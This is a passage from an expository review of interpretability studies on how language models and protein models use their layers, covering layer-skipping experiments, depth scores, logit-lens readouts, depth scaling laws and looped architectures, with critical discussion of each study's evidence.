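Lad, Lee and colleagues did this more systematically in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025). In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Away from the two ends of the network, the models still gave the same top token in 72 to 95% of cases. Swapping did less damage than deleting, as one would expect if neighbouring layers don't depend much on each other's output.

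The first layer was again the main exception. Without it, every model's next-token predictions spread probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models but not in GPT-2.

These percentages are averages over ordinary text, in which many tokens are easy to predict. Removing a layer that the model needs for only one token in twenty could leave 95% of the predictions unchanged. So the result is good evidence that most single layers aren't essential to most predictions, but it doesn't rule out layers that build something important for a few of them.

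### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues suggest that a language model does both, building features in the first half of its layers and refining the prediction in the second. They describe four stages with blurred boundaries, and they looked for signs of each stage in models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The first stage is detokenization, in which the model assembles words from fragments. Attention concentrates on the last few tokens in early layers and spreads out in later layers. In Pythia 2.8B, one early-layer attention head moves information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one. Busigin and Pinter's later causal experiments on split words provide much stronger evidence for this stage.

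In the second stage, which the paper calls feature engineering, the model computes what the words mean in context. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Meanwhile, the logit lens gave very uncertain predictions, so the meaning could be decoded before the model had turned it into a prediction of the next token.

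The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the middle of the network, where the readouts start becoming more certain. To find neurons that might be responsible, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and barely affect the others. They become common in the second half of the network and peak at about 85% of its depth.

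To test whether such neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to predict from 24 tokens of text whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used many prediction neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. But a probe trained only for this task has an advantage over a model that has to choose among all tokens. The result shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but it doesn't show that the model combines that information as the probes do.

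In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", which strongly lower the logits of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. This fits the results of an experiment that ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made its final prediction more certain than normal, and repeating layers at about 80 to 90% of the depth improved scores on some benchmarks. This is some of the better evidence that late layers refine the prediction, because a layer that built a new feature from particular inputs would be unlikely to help when run again on its own output.

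### Looking for building in Llama 3.1 70B

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for evidence that later layers build new features in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 80-layer open-weight model. They mostly used mathematics problems, which should make such building easier to find because a problem with several steps requires the model to use one result to compute the next. Earlier work also suggested that mathematics was a good place to look. When Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, its performance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions changed little, but its performance on mathematics fell substantially.

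The researchers began with the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream:

‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream would have length √n after n layers, so the next contribution would be half as long as the stream after 4 layers and an eighth as long after 64. This decline is gradual, so it can't explain the sharp drop around the middle.

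Csordás and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream. After a short positive stretch near the start, it was mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turned positive at about the same depth as the drop in size. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing features, a positive one as strengthening existing features, and zero as writing something new. They acknowledge that this measure can hide new features. If the stream is (3, 0) and a layer adds (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71, even though the layer also wrote something new in the second dimension.

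Skipping layers gives more direct evidence. Let c be a later layer's normal contribution and c′ its contribution when the model skips an earlier layer. The relative change is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

In the three small networks above, the change in later contributions from skipping a layer is 1 for building, 1 for correcting and 0 for independent contributions. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half often changed later contributions a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Skipping late layers still changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping earlier ones, though, so the late layers matter to the prediction but depend little on one another. This is evidence that the second half is neither building features nor refining the prediction by having each layer correct the one before. The hydra effect shows that language models do correct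 some damage, but that doesn't seem to be the main function of these layers.

This is compatible with the mild effects of deletion that Lad and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Lad's figures show how often the top token stays the same across a million tokens of text, while Csordás's show the largest change in probability at any token in a few problems. A layer can easily have a small effect by the first measure and a large one by the second.

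The researchers next skipped a layer only at tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping nearly any layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, apart from a few layers at the very top. The researchers conclude that late layers adjust the current prediction and don't compute results for later use. Logit lens readouts support this conclusion, since they begin to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

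Part of this result follows from the architecture, because late layers have few attention layers above them to carry their output to other positions. But the number of layers above falls by one at a time, so the architecture alone would produce a gradual decline rather than the abrupt one seen halfway up.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem by building each step on the last, longer problems should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised each layer's importance to future tokens in a depth score:

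depth score = (1e₁ + 2e₂ + 3e₃ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …)

where eₗ is the importance of layer l. In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3.

The score stayed flat as problems got harder, both on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and on MQuAKE, whose questions need a known number of steps. In separate tests on single prompts, the researchers replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average at each layer in turn. For arithmetic, every number in the problem mattered until about the middle of the network, but not after that. The numbers for later steps didn't matter for more layers than those for earlier steps, which suggests that the model doesn't work through the steps one layer after another.

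This is hard to reconcile with the circuit from Dallas through Texas to Austin, or with the silent calculation in which Claude Opus 4.5's intermediate results appeared in order at increasing depths. The studies differ in the questions they address as well as in their models and tasks. As in Haim and McNamee's calendar task, changing a number's vector no longer affects the answer once attention has moved its information to later tokens, but the model could still combine the numbers in several steps at the last token. The depth score would also miss those steps, because it counts only effects on future tokens.

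To test whether deeper models compute anything new, the researchers trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the much deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the middle of the smaller model best predicted the middle of the larger one. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

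The linear maps are weaker evidence than the skipping experiments. A linear map scores well if it predicts the parts of a vector that vary most, but the content that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed for two-step questions accounted for only about a tenth of the variance. A deeper model could therefore have new features that account for little of the variance and still match well. Two models would also match if both built the same features in the same order.

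### What ten problems and a maximum can hide

Most of the results for Llama 3.1 70B come from ten grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. The depth scores use 20 examples for each level of difficulty, and the linear maps use one pair of models. Results were similar for other sizes of Llama 3.1, but the effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Unlike the other models, Qwen 3 32B had early layers that hardly depended on one another, and a single layer around layer 40 gathered most of the information from earlier tokens.

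In the skipping experiments, the researchers reported the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might be needed only rarely. The low values in the second half are more convincing for this reason, since even the most affected token changed little. But the maximum can be the same whether a layer affects one token or many. Suppose skipping a layer has effects of 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the five tokens of an easy problem, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 on those of a hard one. The maximum is 0.9 for both, although the hard problem uses the layer far more. Depth scores based on maxima could therefore stay the same even when harder problems use more of the network. With so few prompts, the researchers could also have missed a computation that needs late layers but occurs in only one problem out of a hundred.

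### Do models use more layers for longer chains of reasoning?

Curth and colleagues tested this with tighter control over difficulty, using family stories that take between 2 and 10 steps of reasoning and always have a single-token answer. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, which did poorly on the task, story length made no such difference.

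They also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one position and layer. If D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, then

recovery = (D after restoring − D with the change) / (D originally − D with the change)

For example, if D is 4 originally, −2 after the change and 1 after restoring, the recovery is 0.5. Restoring the vector at the changed word helps only before other positions have used it. In longer stories, it stopped helping at an earlier layer, so the models had begun passing the information on sooner. On average, the information also reached the last token sooner, leaving more layers to compute the answer. This earlier arrival at the last token didn't recur in stories with a greater variety of relations.

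Models may therefore handle a longer chain by starting in earlier layers. A depth score rises only when importance shifts to later layers, so it would miss an earlier start. That could explain why Csordás and colleagues found no effect of difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B, while Curth and colleagues found one in the same model. Curth and colleagues instead attribute the lack of effect to looser definitions of difficulty and averaging over many answer tokens. They give the same explanation for a study by Yi Hu and colleagues, which also found no systematic effect. The results conflict on whether models ever adapt their use of depth to the problem. The family stories didn't test whether late layers depend on one another, so the results don't conflict on that question.

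The effect became clearer when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. Answers to longer stories then became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, longer than any in training. When the researchers fine-tuned only attention, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, but their answers became readable at similar depths whatever the story's length. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to use all its layers for ten steps has none left for an eleventh. Ordinary models may use their depth less flexibly partly because they need many of their layers for other aspects of language.

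In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning, and measured how deep in the network the prediction for each token settles. They compared the logit lens's readout at each layer with the final prediction and recorded the first layer at which the two were close. They called a token a "deep-thinking token" if this layer was in roughly the last 15% of the network. In one example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after "=" and "+" settled late.

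Answers with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more often right, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model variants and four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. Answer length had an average correlation of −0.59 with accuracy, so longer answers tended to be worse. The researchers also used the share of deep-thinking tokens to choose among several attempts at a question. This matched or beat ordinary majority voting with about half the computation, because they could abandon unpromising attempts early.

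The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it uses the average accuracy of five groups of answers, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. The correlation also ranged widely, down to −0.66 for one model on one set of questions. In addition, a token can count as "settled" while its readout is still changing. If a readout's distance from the final prediction is 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0 at four successive layers and the threshold is 0.5, the token counts as settled at the second layer, even though the distance rises above the threshold at the third.

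Late settling shows that the last layers sometimes change the prediction substantially, so "fine adjustment" doesn't describe what they do for every token. It doesn't show that these layers build new features, because a layer that refines the prediction also changes the readout. It also doesn't show that the late changes cause the better answers.

Models have also become better at reasoning without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). Measurements on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, may therefore be weak evidence of how the strongest current models use their depth.

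### Why more layers help anyway

Deeper models are better, which may seem odd if late layers mostly refine the prediction. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores among 132 open base models, even after they accounted for width.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on averaging. If ℓ layers each estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to this error falls as 1/ℓ.

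To test this, they fitted a formula to about 200 models that DeepMind had trained for its 2022 Chinchilla study:

loss = A/width^α + B/depth^β + C/data^γ + constant

The best fit for β was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with averaging. Smooth refinement, where each layer takes one small step in a continuous process, would give a different value. In small artificial networks trained to imitate such a process, β rose to about 3 once training had converged, so doubling the depth cut the error eightfold. When the process changed at random from layer to layer, β stayed near 1.

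Measurements of the Pythia models are consistent with this. For 99.6% of tokens in Pythia 410M, the middle layers each turned the token's vector by a similar small angle. In deeper models, each layer turned it by less. The changes made by successive layers were nearly at right angles to each other, so the vector did not follow a smooth path.

Right angles between layers' outputs are ambiguous evidence for averaging, however. They would appear if layers estimated the same thing with large independent errors, but also if each layer wrote a different new feature. Lad and colleagues also found that late MLPs in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL write almost at right angles to their neighbours, and took this as a sign of specialisation. The same observation therefore supports opposite conclusions in the two papers, and we could only decide between them by knowing what the layers write.

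Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling. They also allow for some building of new features, since a model might have a few groups of layers with different jobs and averaging inside each group. To illustrate this, they disrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about the tower's location and then restored single vectors in Pythia 12B. Restoring a vector helped the model answer "Seattle" in two separate regions. One was in earlier layers at the tower's name, where the model seems to retrieve facts about it, and the other was in later layers, where it seems to extract the city. Greff and colleagues proposed a similar grouping of layers for image networks in 2016. Such grouping would also explain how a model can build an answer in two or three steps although most of its layers look alike.

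### The same pattern in protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that late layers refine predictions only because of something peculiar to language, such as the need to rank tens of thousands of possible tokens. It reports similar tests on 26 protein models, which predict the amino acids in a protein from only about 20 possibilities. Some of the models predict the next amino acid, while others fill in missing ones or gradually remove noise from a sequence.

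In most families of protein language models, skipping a late layer had little effect on what later layers computed at other positions, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. The researchers also used each layer's readout to predict mutation effects and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. In the larger ESM2 models, the predictions improved mostly up to the middle layers and only slightly after that. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a large vocabulary or on predicting the next token.

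ESM3, which was trained on protein structures and functions as well as sequences, was an exception. Skipping its early layers had little effect, and its mutation predictions hardly improved over the first 60% of its layers. In those layers, its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar, but they diverged afterward. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly align the two kinds of input and that the later layers do most of the remaining processing. If so, where refinement happens depends on what a model has to do first, and it isn't a general rule that late layers refine the prediction in deep networks.

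### Changing the architecture or the training

A looped model runs the same layers several times, so it can reuse in later passes anything it learns to do in an early one. This should make it easier to build new features, because an ordinary transformer that needs the same operation at layer 10 and layer 30 has to learn it twice. Csordás and colleagues trained small versions of an ordinary transformer and a looped design called MoEUT on arithmetic and compared them. They also trained versions to predict only the answers, since the numbers in a question are mostly unpredictable and learning to predict them might use up layers.

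MoEUT used more of its depth, and how much it used seemed to depend more on the problem. Its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the results were:

| Model | Learned to predict questions and answers | Learned to predict answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

The researchers judged depth use by eye from four problems, so this evidence is only suggestive. But all the models they trained from scratch, including the ordinary transformers, used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The architecture therefore allows a model to build its answer in stages, and Llama's flat depth scores must be partly due to its training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic made little difference, unlike the full retraining in Curth and colleagues' experiment. The two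 experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so it is unclear why their results differed.

Sparse models may also use their depth better. ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts protein model, had the usual weak late layers, but the pattern didn't become stronger as the model grew. Siji and colleagues suggest testing looped designs on proteins too, along with models that gain layers during training. Sun and colleagues propose changing how layer norm scales its output at different depths, so that later layers learn to contribute more.
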